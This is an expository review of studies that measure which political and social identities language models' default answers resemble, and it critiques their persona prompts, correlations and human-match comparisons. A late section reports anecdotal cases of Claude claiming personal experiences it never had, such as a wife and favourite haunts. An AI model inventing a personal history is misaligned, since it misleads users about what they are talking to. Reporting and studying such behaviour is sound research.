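| Statement | Default | Average Democrat | Average Republican | Gap to Democrat | Gap to Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 2.41 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 2.05 | 2.36 | 1.37 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 1.36 | 1.18 | 2.12 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 11 | 1.87 | 2.35 | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
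| 58 | 1.95 | 2.29 | 1.16 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Mean | | | | 0.26 | 0.82 |

On these five statements, the model's default answers are about three times as far from the Republican persona's answers as from the Democrat persona's. On four of them, the default answer also lies between the two personas' answers, so the default looks like a milder version of the model's Democrat.

These statements illustrate the method but aren't representative of the whole questionnaire. They come from a table of ten statements that Motoki and colleagues chose because the default answers to them varied either the most or the least. The default answers to these statements correlate at 0.98 with the impersonated Democrat's answers and at −0.89 with the impersonated Republican's, but across all 62 statements the correlation with the Republican's answers is only −0.12.

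The example also shows why a correlation should be reported with a distance. Replacing the average Democrat with the radical one raises the mean gap on these statements from 0.26 to 0.44. Over the full questionnaire, the same change lowers the correlation only from 0.957 to 0.935. Correlation ignores intensity, so a model that answered "agree" wherever a radical answered "strongly agree", and "disagree" wherever the radical answered "strongly disagree", would correlate perfectly with the radical.

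### Radicals, neutral questions, countries and professions

Motoki and colleagues included the radical personas as a dose-response test, an idea from medicine. If the model understands what a Republican is, its answers as a radical Republican should be further from a Democratic default than its answers as an ordinary Republican. The correlation with the default answers fell from −0.118 for the ordinary Republican persona to −0.859 for the radical one.

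They take the drop in slope from 0.838 for the average Democrat to 0.601 for the radical Democrat as a sign of weaker agreement. Most of that drop occurs because the radical persona expresses much the same pattern of views more strongly. Dividing each standardized coefficient by its slope gives the spread of the persona's mean answers relative to the default's, which is 1.14 for the average Democrat and 1.56 for the radical.

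The average Republican's answers are harder to interpret. Their relative spread is only 0.61, so they cluster around the middle of the scale. On statement 1, the average Republican agreed more strongly than the average Democrat (2.41 against 2.01), while the radical Republican disagreed (0.81). Making the persona more radical shouldn't reverse its answer. The model's impersonation of the average Republican may have been muddled, in which case its near-zero correlation with the default would be poor evidence about Republican views.

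The placebo test used 62 politically neutral questions, which ChatGPT wrote and the researchers checked by hand to make sure the answers didn't depend on politics. Both personas' answers correlated strongly with the default answers, so the party labels don't push answers apart on every subject. A placebo persona would also show how far an irrelevant identity moves the answers on taxation or crime, which neutral questions can't show.

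They also repeated the main test with personas from Brazil and the United Kingdom. The default answers correlated at 0.97 with those of a supporter of Lula, Brazil's left-wing president, and at 0.98 with those of a Labour supporter. They correlated more negatively with the answers of Jair Bolsonaro and Conservative Party supporters than with those of the average Republican.

The profession test is the only one that uses information from outside the model. Motoki and colleagues picked six professions whose politics other researchers had measured, had the model impersonate a member of each, and compared the answers with those it gave when impersonating a Democrat and a Republican.

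- The journalist correlated at 0.94 with the Democrat, although 44% of American journalists in one survey called themselves "middle of the road" and 39% said they leaned left.
- The businessman was only slightly closer to the Republican, although Republican chief executives outnumber Democratic ones by about three to one.
- The soldier was closer to the Democrat. In the poll they cite, 34% of veterans and serving personnel were Republicans and 29% were Democrats.

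They count these results as more evidence of Democratic bias. But if the model answers like a Democrat when impersonating a soldier, that is also a sign that its impersonations contain some of its default views, and the main result relies on those impersonations being accurate.

### One prompt for all three answers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* that the study gave little evidence about ChatGPT, partly because it tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT didn't use. When they put the 62 statements to ChatGPT, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and directly answered only five. GPT-3.5, which powered the free version, declined to give an opinion on 33 and directly answered 24. Offering multiple-choice options raised the share of direct answers to about 80% for both models.

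The model in the study never declined to answer, because the prompt required a fixed output format. Its "default" answers are therefore the ones it gives when it has to choose. Most people who asked GPT-4 the same questions in 2023 would have received no opinion.

A more serious flaw in the prompt was that each answer depended on the ones written before it. A single request listed dozens of statements and asked the model to write, for each one, its own choice, then the average Democrat's, then the average Republican's. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, reversed the order of the parties and found that the model's own answers then matched the Republican's most of the time. This suggests that the model tended to repeat its own choice for whichever party came first. Fraser also found strong evidence that the model stopped following the task partway through the list and began responding to every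 statement the same way.

Repeating the questionnaire 100 times averages out random variation but not the order effect, because the parties came in the same order every time. Putting each identity in a separate conversation would remove it.

Fraser's result undermines the study's evidence but doesn't show that its conclusion was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that ChatGPT may well express liberal views. Törnberg and Schimmel's comparison with real survey answers also suggests a liberal leaning, though it used newer models.

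### Why a matching Democrat proves little

Even with separate conversations, a high correlation between the model's default answers and its answers as a Democrat would have two possible explanations. The default could be Democratic, or the model could be impersonating a Democrat by starting from its default answers and adjusting a few.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the Democrat persona's answers are a blend, with a share w from the default and the remaining 1 − w from the views of real Democrats:

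Personaᵢ = w × Defaultᵢ + (1 − w) × RealDemocratᵢ

Suppose also that the default and the real Democrats' views are equally spread out but completely unrelated. The correlation between the default and the persona is then

r = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

If half of the persona comes from the default, r is 0.71. If 77% does, r is 0.96, about what Motoki and colleagues reported, even though this default has nothing in common with real Democrats. The actual persona can't be exactly such a blend, because blending would make its answers milder than the default's, and its answers were more emphatic. But a persona that exaggerated the default would correlate with it just as strongly.

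The contrast between the two parties could come from the prompt, since the match seems to have followed whichever party came first. The contrast may therefore not be evidence against the idea that the model built all its personas from its default. It would be good evidence if the Republican had failed to match in both party orders, because a model that built every persona from its default would have produced a matching Republican too.

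Answers from real Democrats and Republicans can settle this because they don't depend on how the model represents either group. More personas or rounds would not be enough, since those answers all come from the same model.

### Replacing the imagined voter with real ones

In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) had GPT-4 take Pew's political typology quiz 200 times as an "average American" and compared its answers to 19 of the questions with those of people Pew had surveyed in 2021. They counted respondents as left-wing if they rated Joe Biden at 70 or more out of 100 and Donald Trump at 15 or less, and as right-wing if they did the opposite. After putting all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, they regressed GPT-4's answers as the average American on each group's answers, then did the same with the average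 answers of all real respondents.

| Answers compared | Slope on left-wing respondents | Slope on right-wing respondents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as an average American | 0.752 | 0.056 |
| Real average American | 0.447 | 0.051 |

The second row shows that the real public was closer to left-wing respondents than to right-wing ones on these questions, so a model that leans left on the quiz isn't necessarily biased. Motoki and colleagues base their claim on the difference between 0.752 and 0.447.

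The follow-up meets several of the earlier objections. It tested GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Each prompt contained a single persona, so the order of the parties couldn't matter. The standard of comparison came from people rather than from the model's own impersonations, which avoids the circularity. Motoki and colleagues also found that the running average of the answers settled after about 100 rounds.

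Other objections still apply, since the prompt again presented all the questions together and required bare choices, this time in JSON. More importantly, the experiment no longer tests the default voice, because an "average American" is a persona and the prompt specified that the responses should not count as GPT-4's own opinions. The result shows what GPT-4 treats as normal in America. That is part of a default worldview, but it isn't the same as the views GPT-4 expresses when nobody assigns it an identity.

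Comparing slopes also has a statistical problem, because a slope depends on how spread out the answers are as well as on how well they match. The correlations with left-wing respondents, calculated from the share of variation each regression explains, are 0.73 for GPT-4's average American and 0.80 for the real public. By that measure, the real public matched them slightly better than the persona did. The persona has the steeper slope because its answers vary almost twice as much from question to question. That would be expected if GPT-4 answers decisively, as a single imagined person, while averaging the answers of millions of people who disagree gives a result near the middle.

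Either a left lean or a persona more decisive than a real average could explain the gap between the slopes. With only 19 questions, and treating the two estimates as independent, the gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

To test GPT-4 without multiple choice, Motoki and colleagues had it write one-paragraph essays on the quiz's 19 themes from a "general", a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, with 20 essays for each. A second language model scored how similar the essays were in meaning. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes, closer to the right-wing ones on four, and tied on two. The lean toward the left-wing essays was largest on government services and offensive speech, and American military supremacy was among the themes with the largest lean toward the right-wing ones.

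A single score for the whole questionnaire would hide this variation between themes. But GPT-4 wrote all three sets of essays, so the comparison again relies on the model's own portrayals of left and right. Its general essay on government services may resemble its left-wing one because its general view is left-wing, or because it writes left-wing essays by lightly editing its general one.

### Adding a centrist persona

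If a model's default answers express one party's view, its answers under a centrist persona should be different. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Each model took the Political Compass Test with no persona, as a centrist, and as a member of each of the test's four quadrants, such as the libertarian left.

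To avoid relying on one prompt, Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 combinations of language, framing, instructions, answer format, option order and persona wording for each identity. Option order alone can make a model appear to have an ideology. With the options in their usual order, a model that always picked the first one would score +4.36, on the authoritarian side of a scale from −10 to +10, whatever the statements were about. Averaging over reversed orders and labels brings this score back to zero.

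They then measured how often the model's most likely answer to a statement was a "strongly" option and how often it leaned left or libertarian. Answers that ignored the content would score 50% on both. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family, with the economic statements first and the social ones second.

| Model and persona | "Strongly" answers | Left or libertarian answers |
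|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 61% / 57% | 71% / 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B, centrist | 21% / 26% | 64% / 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B, libertarian left | 82% / 85% | 84% / 94% |
| Qwen 3 32B, none | 67% / 66% | 67% / 69% |
| Qwen 3 32B, centrist | 41% / 47% | 64% / 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B, libertarian left | 83% / 84% | 79% / 89% |

When asked to answer as a centrist, each model gave milder answers than it did by default, but largely stayed on the same side. This fits the idea that a model's default views pass for neutral.

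It could also portray a centrist accurately. One statement on the test asserts racial superiority, and rejecting it counts as a libertarian answer. Most moderate people would reject it, so real centrists might also give libertarian answers well over half the time. Debevc and colleagues warn that the test's midpoint is not the average position of any actual public. The study has no answers from people who call themselves centrists, which would be needed to decide between these readings.

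A model's default can also fall near the centre of the compass without reflecting moderate views. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, looks moderate if judged only by its average position, but it scored 50% on direction under every persona, so its answers didn't depend on what the statements said.

When Gemma 3 27B was assigned an authoritarian-left persona, 89% of its economic answers were left-wing as requested, but only 53% of its social answers were authoritarian. For most of the other models, the social figure was 50% or below. One authoritarian-left persona rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. The models' written explanations contained almost no refusals. The models may have kept their default social views despite the assigned persona, although Debevc and colleagues can't rule out other causes, such as a shortage of left-wing authoritarians in the training text.

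The comparison is clearer with personas that the model plays well. On the economic scale, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 by default, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. Its default was therefore about twice as far from the free-market persona as from the Marxist one, but still 4.69 points from the latter.

### Adding a political label to an ordinary persona

The prompt "You are a Republican" adds both a persona and a party, so comparing its answers with the model's defaults mixes two effects. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*. They gave seven open models 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, such as "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics", and had them answer the Political Compass Test as each person. They then added either "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to the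 same descriptions and ran the test again, so the difference between the two runs is the effect of the label alone.

Without a label, most of the personas landed in the left-libertarian quadrant for every model. Again, the model's default could be affecting the answers it gives as a persona, or the personas themselves could lean that way, since the collection doesn't represent any population and includes people such as campaigners against water privatisation. Results were broadly similar for 20,000 personas from a second synthetic collection.

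In the three largest models, which have at least 70 billion parameters, the right-authoritarian label moved the average persona 4.7–5.6 points on the economic axis and 6.9–7.2 on the social axis. The left-libertarian label moved it only 0.9–1.8 points on the economic axis and 1.9–2.4 on the social axis, in the opposite direction. GPT-5.1 showed the same imbalance in a small check with 100 personas. As with the asker cues in the previous section, part of the imbalance arises because most personas started on the left-libertarian side and had less room to move further that way.

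Room to move can't explain the smaller models' results. In three of the four, the left-libertarian label moved economic answers to the right. Qwen2.5-7B moved 2.83 points to the right, further than the 1.59 points it moved under the "right-authoritarian" label. These models may have responded to "libertarian", which usually refers to free-market politics in American English, and ignored "left". Bernardelle and colleagues don't test this explanation. Whatever the reason, a researcher who used this persona to represent the left would have measured the default against the wrong thing.

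### Environmental attitudes under 11 identities

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) applied the same design outside party politics in *Greener Than Humans?*. They gave 31 models 17 questions from a German government survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 adults had answered in 2024. The answers give two scores from 0 to 10, one for emotional concern about the environment and one for beliefs about it. With no role assigned, 19 models scored above the German average on both and only four scored below it on both. Most differences were modest, and 22 models fell within one standard deviation of the average.

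However, the baseline prompt did include some identity, because it described the user as living in a two-person household in a large German city. If city dwellers are more environmentally minded than other Germans, or if models portray them that way, this detail could have raised the scores a little.

Kunkel and colleagues then tested 11 identities on three of the models. Six were professional roles, such as a chief financial officer and a campaigner at a non-governmental organisation, which they worded both as "You are" and as "I am". The other five were attitude types from the German survey, ranging from committed environmentalists to two kinds of opponents. They worded these only as "I am", so the attitude types are asker cues, not personas. The table gives distances on the plane formed by the two scores.

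| Model | Average shift, "You are" a role | Average shift, "I am" a role | Average distance from the real attitude types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 2.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 2.25 |

The first two columns show how far a role moves a model but not in which direction. The campaigner generally raised both scores, and an economically liberal politician generally lowered them. The financial officer and a start-up founder produced scores closer to the default, though often a little below it.

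The last column shows how far a model's version of a group is from the group itself, which Motoki and colleagues couldn't measure in 2023. The typical error was about two points, at least as large as most of the shifts that the roles produced. This comparison is rough because the errors come from the attitude types and the shifts from the professions. Still, a default answer that seemed to be one point from a model's impersonation of a climate sceptic could easily be three points from the answers of real sceptics.

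In another part of the study, Kunkel and colleagues avoided that error by comparing the default answers directly with the real groups' average scores. The default answers of all 31 models tended to be closer to the averages of the committed, the individually sustainable and the ambivalent types than to those of either group of opponents.

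## Finding which social identity the default voice resembles

Researchers can also search for the identity that a default voice most resembles by comparing the model's default answers with many identities. In a least-change search, they add each identity to the prompt as a persona and see which one changes the model's output least. A human-match search uses no personas and instead compares the default answers with those of real people to see which group they fit best.

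The two searches can point to different groups. Suppose a model rates how offensive a comment is, giving it 2 out of 5 by default, 2.1 as a retired farmer and 2.6 as a student, while real retired farmers give it 3.0 on average and real students 2.2. The least-change search picks the farmer because the model simulates farmers inaccurately, while the human-match search picks the student.

### Matching the default to real people

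In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find which people a language model's opinions most resemble. They used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice survey questions with people's answers. To find a model's default opinions, they asked each question in a standard template with no added context. They then added demographic information in three ways to measure steerability, which is how reliably a persona prompt moves a model to the views it calls for. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, summarise the earlier paper as finding that the models leaned towards the views of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Roman Catholic people.

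Sun and colleagues ran a similar search with judgments instead of opinions. They used POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 ratings from a representative sample of Americans. It includes 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness and 3,718 emails rated for politeness, both on a scale of 1 to 5. Nine models predicted how "a person" would rate each text. For each group of raters, Sun and colleagues measured the gap between each model's rating and the group's average, then tested whether that gap was larger than the gap for White raters.

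| Raters | Extra distance on offensiveness | Models significantly further | Extra distance on politeness | Models significantly further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.07 to 0.32 | 6 of 9 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 9 of 9 |
| Asian | 0.02 to 0.27 | 7 of 9 | 0.11 to 0.21 | 9 of 9 |

The paper concludes that all nine models are closer to White raters on both tasks, but its figures support this only for politeness. On offensiveness, one model, Tulu2-7B, was significantly closer to Black raters. Gender mattered much less. Five models were significantly closer to women on politeness, by at most 0.07 points.

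Some of the racial gap could come from the number of raters. White raters covered all 1,500 comments, while Black raters covered 1,003 and Asian raters 708, so the averages for those two groups probably rest on fewer ratings per comment. Suppose half of each group rates a comment 1, the other half rates it 3, and the model predicts 2. If many White raters score the comment, their average will be close to 2 and the model will look accurate. If only one Black rater scores it, the average will be 1 or 3 and the model will look a full point off, even though the two groups hold the same views. Consistent with this, the averages varied much more from comment to comment for Black and Asian raters (standard deviations of 1.27 and 1.15) than for White raters (0.79).

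Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, avoided this problem by comparing models with individual raters. They gave the same kinds of text to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sampled three human ratings for each text. The models' ratings were further from Black raters' than from White raters', by 0.19–0.22 points on offensiveness and 0.14–0.15 points on politeness. They were not significantly further from Asian raters' on either task. This is consistent with noisy averages having inflated the Asian gap in the earlier study, although the two studies also used different models.

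Age had a larger effect than race on offensiveness. The distance grew by about 0.01 points for each year of a rater's age, or roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. On politeness, the models matched people without a high school diploma worst, by about 0.34 to 0.57 points compared with other education levels, but that group supplied only 76 of the 11,151 ratings. Gender and occupation had no significant effect. Together, the traits explained little of the variation, and Schäfer and colleagues conclude that neither model has a clear default persona.

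### Testing more models and more datasets

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) ran the largest search of this kind in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They tested 23 open models on offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of tweets, using 43,402 ratings from 971 people. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings in each group. The score is 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, so 1 is a perfect match.

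All the base models and at least most of the assistant-trained ones matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for assistants. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.089 equals moving about 36% of the probability by one step. Every model also matched college graduates better than people with a high school education when the tasks were pooled, while the scores for men and women were within 0.01 of each other. When Occhipinti and colleagues gave each group the same number of raters, the racial gaps shrank, but the order stayed the same for the assistants and most of the base models.

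Eleven of the models came in both base and assistant versions, and comparing the two helps show what assistant training changes. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most assistants were closest to the youngest. The lean towards White raters was already present in the base models, so assistant training can't be its only source.

A result from one dataset may not hold in another. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets of offensive or hateful language, with 219,359 ratings in total. The models' ratings correlated better with women's in four datasets and with men's in the fifth. The only racial gap that appeared in every dataset was between White and Black raters. For GPT-4o mini, this gap was smallest in a dataset where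 the correlation was 0.47 with White raters and 0.42 with Black raters, and largest in POPQUORN, where the correlations were 0.67 and 0.42.

Alipour and colleagues then used individual ratings to predict whether a model and a person would choose the same label. Race, gender and dataset explained very little of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 1 is a perfect fit). The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213 when they added how much people disagreed about the text, how easily the rater took offence compared with others, how closely the rater agreed with their own group, and the label itself. A model tuned to flag offensive content will match people who take offence easily, and a dataset may happen to contain more such people in one group than another.

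A small gap between Black and White raters remained after these adjustments. The odds of matching the model were about 11% lower for a Black rater. If a White rater had a 60% chance of agreeing with the model, a comparable Black rater would have a chance of about 57%. This is good evidence that the default voice leans toward White raters' views, but it would be misleading to describe the voice as a White person on this basis.

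### Changing the identity and measuring the output

Schäfer and colleagues also looked for the personas that changed the default ratings least. They prompted the models with the gender, race, age, occupation and education of each human rater and measured how far the ratings moved from the default. For GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings, the average change was 0.18 points for White personas, 0.21 for Asian and 0.22 for Black. For politeness, it was 0.25 for White and Black personas and 0.24 for Asian ones. The default answers fitted Black raters worst of any racial group, yet Black personas moved the ratings little more than White ones did. Schäfer and colleagues consider these results compatible, because a model can represent a group poorly by default and still change very little when asked to answer as a member of it.

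The clearest pattern was in Claude's politeness ratings, where the change grew from 0.16 points for personas aged 18–24 to 0.26 for those over 65. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved more for non-binary personas (0.29) than for male or female ones (0.18 and 0.20), but its politeness ratings did not show the same difference.

They also used placebo personas with a height, a star sign, a favourite colour, something the person enjoys and a house number from 6 to 1265. The placebos changed the ratings substantially, sometimes more than the demographic personas did, but no particular height or house number had a consistent effect.

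This happened partly because Schäfer and colleagues measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. If 10% of ratings rise by one point and 10% fall by one point, the average rating stays the same but the average size of the change is 0.2. An average change of 0.19 is therefore weak evidence that a persona has altered the model's view. Each experiment also ran only once, with the models at their default settings, so some ratings would probably have changed if the same prompt had been repeated. A second run of the unprompted condition would have shown how many ratings change without a persona.

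In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) applied a least-change search to conversation. GPT-4o wrote 100 scenarios in which one person, Alex, approaches another, Blake, for example to ask a supervisor for permission to present a project. In half of them, Blake had power over Alex. Five small models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote Blake's reply first with no demographic details, then with an identity for each person, such as a Caucasian Alex and a Hispanic Blake.

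They measured the difference between replies with cosine distance. A separate program turns each reply into a list of 768 numbers meant to capture its meaning. If a and b are the lists for two replies, the distance is

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The identity with the smallest average distance from the unprompted reply counts as the default. The table shows the results for Blake, whose part the model plays.

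| Trait | Identity closest to the default | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | Able-bodied | 5 of 5 |
| Age | Middle-aged | 4 of 5 |
| Nationality | Native-born | 4 of 5 |
| Religion | Atheist | 4 of 5 |
| Race | Caucasian | 3 of 5 |
| Politics | Centrist | 3 of 5 |
| Appearance | Average-looking | 3 of 5 |
| Gender | Male or female | 2 of 5 each |

Tan and Lee describe the default persona as a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, atheistic male with centrist views. But "male" came out ahead only for Alex, the person the model was addressing, while male and female tied for Blake. The paper refers to nine demographic axes but lists only eight. The 111 identity pairs from those eight, plus the unprompted version, account for all 112 replies per scenario.

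Some of the agreement between models could easily be chance. If every model's closest identity were random, at least three of the five models would agree 63% of the time for politics and appearance, which had three options each, and 29% of the time for race, which had five. All five would agree on one of three options only about 1% of the time, so the able-bodied result is much less likely to be chance than the centrist one. Tan and Lee also varied one trait at a time, so they never tested a persona that combined the traits they describe.

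### What a small change in text means

Even a reliable least-change result may be weak evidence of a shared worldview. A label can leave a reply unchanged because it gives the model nothing to add. People seldom mention that they are able-bodied or native-born, so a reply from someone with that label reads like a reply from anyone. An immigrant label tends to prompt the model to mention immigration, even if the label wouldn't change the speaker's decision. The identity that changes replies least may therefore be one that people rarely mention, rather than the one whose opinions the model shares.

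Style also affects cosine distance. When Gemma 2 played an old person talking to a young one, it added words such as "honey" and "kid", and these replies were among the furthest from the default. The same advice without the endearments would be closer to the default. Cosine distance can also understate differences in substance, since "I can approve this" and "I can't approve this" express opposite decisions in nearly identical words.

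Tan and Lee's centrist result could be misleading. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, six newer models answered survey questions more like Democrats than Republicans by default. Tan and Lee's scenarios were mostly about everyday matters such as work, housing and healthcare, where a centrist label may have made little difference. A placebo label such as "left-handed" would help test this. If a left-handed Blake were as close to the default as a centrist one, the centrist result would not be evidence of the default's politics.

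Occhipinti and colleagues' data allow both searches on the same texts. The table shows how much each racial persona changed the assistants' average rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Persona | Offensiveness | Politeness | Intimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.026 | +0.051 | −0.017 |
| Black | +0.080 | +0.003 | +0.030 |
| Asian | +0.010 | +0.029 | +0.001 |

The persona with the smallest average shift from the default was Asian for offensiveness and intimacy, and Black for politeness. The human-match search instead matched the default to White raters on all three tasks. Changes on different texts can cancel out in these averages, so measuring the change on each text might give a different order. Still, the disagreement would be expected if a persona's effect depends on the model's stereotype of the group. Women rated offensiveness almost the same as the average person did (+0.003), but a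 female persona raised the assistants' ratings by 0.039. In a least-change search, that shift would count as distance between the default and women, although real women's ratings were no further from the default's than men's were.

### Words that mark a group

Researchers can look at which words change instead of how much the text changes. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) introduced the marked-word count in *Marked Personas*, and later studies of persona wording also used it. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write 2,700 self-descriptions covering 15 combinations of race and gender, from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They looked for words that distinguished each named group from White people and men, whom they treated as unmarked.

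Comparing raw frequencies would give too much weight to rare words, since a word that appears twice in one set of texts and never in another has an infinite ratio. The log-odds method corrects for this by adding counts from a larger background collection, called the prior. Suppose a word appears a times in A words about the named group, b times in B words about the unmarked group, and p times in a prior of P words. Then

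δ = ln[(a + p) / (A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) / (B + P − b − p)]

z = δ / √(1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p))

Here δ measures how much more strongly the word is associated with the named group than with the unmarked group, and z is δ divided by its standard error. A word counts as distinctive if z is above 1.96. Suppose there are 10,000 words about each group and a prior of the same size. If "resilience" appears 30 times for Black women, 3 times for the unmarked group and 10 times in the prior, then δ is 1.13 and z is 3.5, so the word counts. A word that appears twice for Black women, never for the unmarked group and once in the prior has almost the same δ, 1.10, but its z is only 0.95, so it doesn't count. For a combined group such as Black women, a word had to pass the test against both White people and men.

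The distinctive words for Black women included "strength" and "resilience", and those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate". "Culture" or "heritage" was distinctive for several non-White groups, as were "identity" and "norms" for non-binary people. The distinctive words for White people were mostly physical, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". Words associated with men included "beard", "jeans" and "sports", and for GPT-3.5 they also included "friendly" and "casually".

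Almost none of these words are negative, but they show that the models describe groups unevenly. The models tended to describe a White person by appearance and ordinary habits, while other people were also given a heritage to be proud of or hardship to overcome. This suggests that the models treat whiteness as needing little explanation, much as the word "lion" needs no mention of sex.

*Marked Personas* cannot show which identity is the default, because Cheng and colleagues chose White and male as the reference groups in advance. The descriptions of White people also came from prompts that used the word "White", so they don't show how the model writes without a racial label. A direct test would be to prompt the model for descriptions of "a person", then count the words that distinguish them from descriptions of each named group. If White is the model's default race, the descriptions of White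 people should differ least from those of "a person", even after excluding words such as "blonde" that the label itself calls for.

### Countries and languages

These studies mostly used English texts and American categories. *Towards measuring the representation of subjective global opinions in language models* (Durmus and colleagues, 2023) extended the question to public opinion around the world. Occhipinti and colleagues cite it, among other works, for the finding that unprompted models align more closely with some groups than with others. A researcher can look for a model's national default by prompting it with different countries, but a country prompt is still a persona, so the answers depend on the model's idea of that country. Researchers can avoid naming an identity by changing the language of the question instead.

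Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared the two approaches using 600 requests for advice about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum. Eight models answered in English as a "native speaker" of each of 12 other languages. They also answered translations of the requests in those languages, and Won and Hu translated the written replies back into English. In a separate task, the models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and redirecting the problem, for instance by seeking a compromise.

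| Condition | Confront | Withdraw | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 13.9% | 52.0% |
| English, "native speaker" persona | 32.3% | 14.3% | 53.4% |
| Answering in the other language | 28.8% | 13.5% | 57.6% |

Changing the language reduced confrontation by 5.3 points, while the persona reduced it by only 1.8, about a third as much. The persona reproduced about a quarter of the change in redirection. Written advice from personas had more positive and friendly wording than advice in the other language, but it offered less concrete help and gave less attention to the other person's feelings.

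In one example, a woman asks about a boyfriend who responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean reply, translated back, expresses hope that he won't hear her feedback as an attack. When given the persona of a native Korean speaker writing in English, the model tells him to take responsibility.

Won and Hu tried two other wordings of the persona on a smaller set of questions, and both produced more confrontation than answering in the other language. The difference went the same way for all 12 languages when they kept only the questions whose meaning was best preserved in translation. But translation may still soften or sharpen advice in ways that their similarity score doesn't detect. They also had no answers from real speakers, so they couldn't tell which method represents Koreans or Swedes better. Their results do show that a model can have different defaults in different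 languages, and that a persona in English stays closer to the English default.

### Personal details that models invent

Language models sometimes mention personal experiences they have never had. In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, Guive collected examples of Claude doing this from his own conversations and from Twitter. Claude had claimed to have a Japanese wife and to have met the writer Gwern. It also repeatedly suggested Caffè Strada, a café in Berkeley, as a setting for a story. When asked for its favourite books, it named works such as *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *The Remains of the Day*. Guive describes the character as an idealised liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley, and notes that he has never seen Claude write "as a teen mom" or "as a long haul truck driver".

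He attributes this to traits occurring together in the training text. If assistant training teaches a model to value "human flourishing", the model also learns that it is playing someone from the circles where people use that phrase. It can then fill in that person's books, city and job, even though nobody chose them.

An advantage of this probe is that the researcher supplies no identity, but the evidence is anecdotal. Nobody counted how often Claude invented a detail, and people are more likely to post surprising ones. The model may also be imitating the user. Guive accepts that this happens but thinks it can't explain everything, because his question about books was in neutral English and many of the invented details came from users elsewhere. In his own informal tests, Claude consistently wrote as if it knew the area when given a scene set on the California coast, but not when given a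 passage about a Mongolian nature reserve. But when he asked in French about favourite books, he got a rather different answer, so the Berkeley character may depend partly on using English.

*The Personality Trap* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which models invented people from answers to a personality test that gave no demographic details. Llama 3.2 3B made all of them male. Llama 3.1 70B made 78% of them male, with little variation across ten sets of people. The male share rose to 94% or fell to 70% when the researchers pushed certain personality traits to extremes. The invented people also tended to be young and White, with secular or Christian beliefs. These results are much easier to interpret than a collection of screenshots, but inventing another person is a different task from speaking about oneself.

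### Where the methods disagree

The table brings together what each kind of evidence suggests. The political entry in the second column includes the survey comparisons from earlier sections.

| Trait | Best match with real people | Least change in output | Details the model invents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White over Black | Caucasian in dialogue, but not in average ratings | White |
| Gender | No clear default | Male and female tied | Male in two Llama models |
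| Age | Younger for most assistants | Middle-aged in dialogue | Young |
| Education | College graduate | No clear default | College-educated (anecdotal) |
| Religion | Protestant or Catholic in 2023 | Atheist in dialogue | Secular or Christian |
| Politics | Moderate in 2023, Democratic in 2026 | Centrist in dialogue | Liberal (anecdotal) |

The studies disagree partly because each can find a resemblance only to the identities it includes. Tan and Lee didn't vary education, and POPQUORN has no data on religion. The studies also tested different models. The results on religion come from different model generations as well as different methods, so they don't show that one method is wrong.

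A model's survey answers and its conversation could resemble different social identities. For example, a model could answer survey questions about work and family as Protestants do without ever mentioning God. Assigning it a Protestant persona would still change its conversation more than assigning it an atheist one, because the Protestant persona would bring in religious language.

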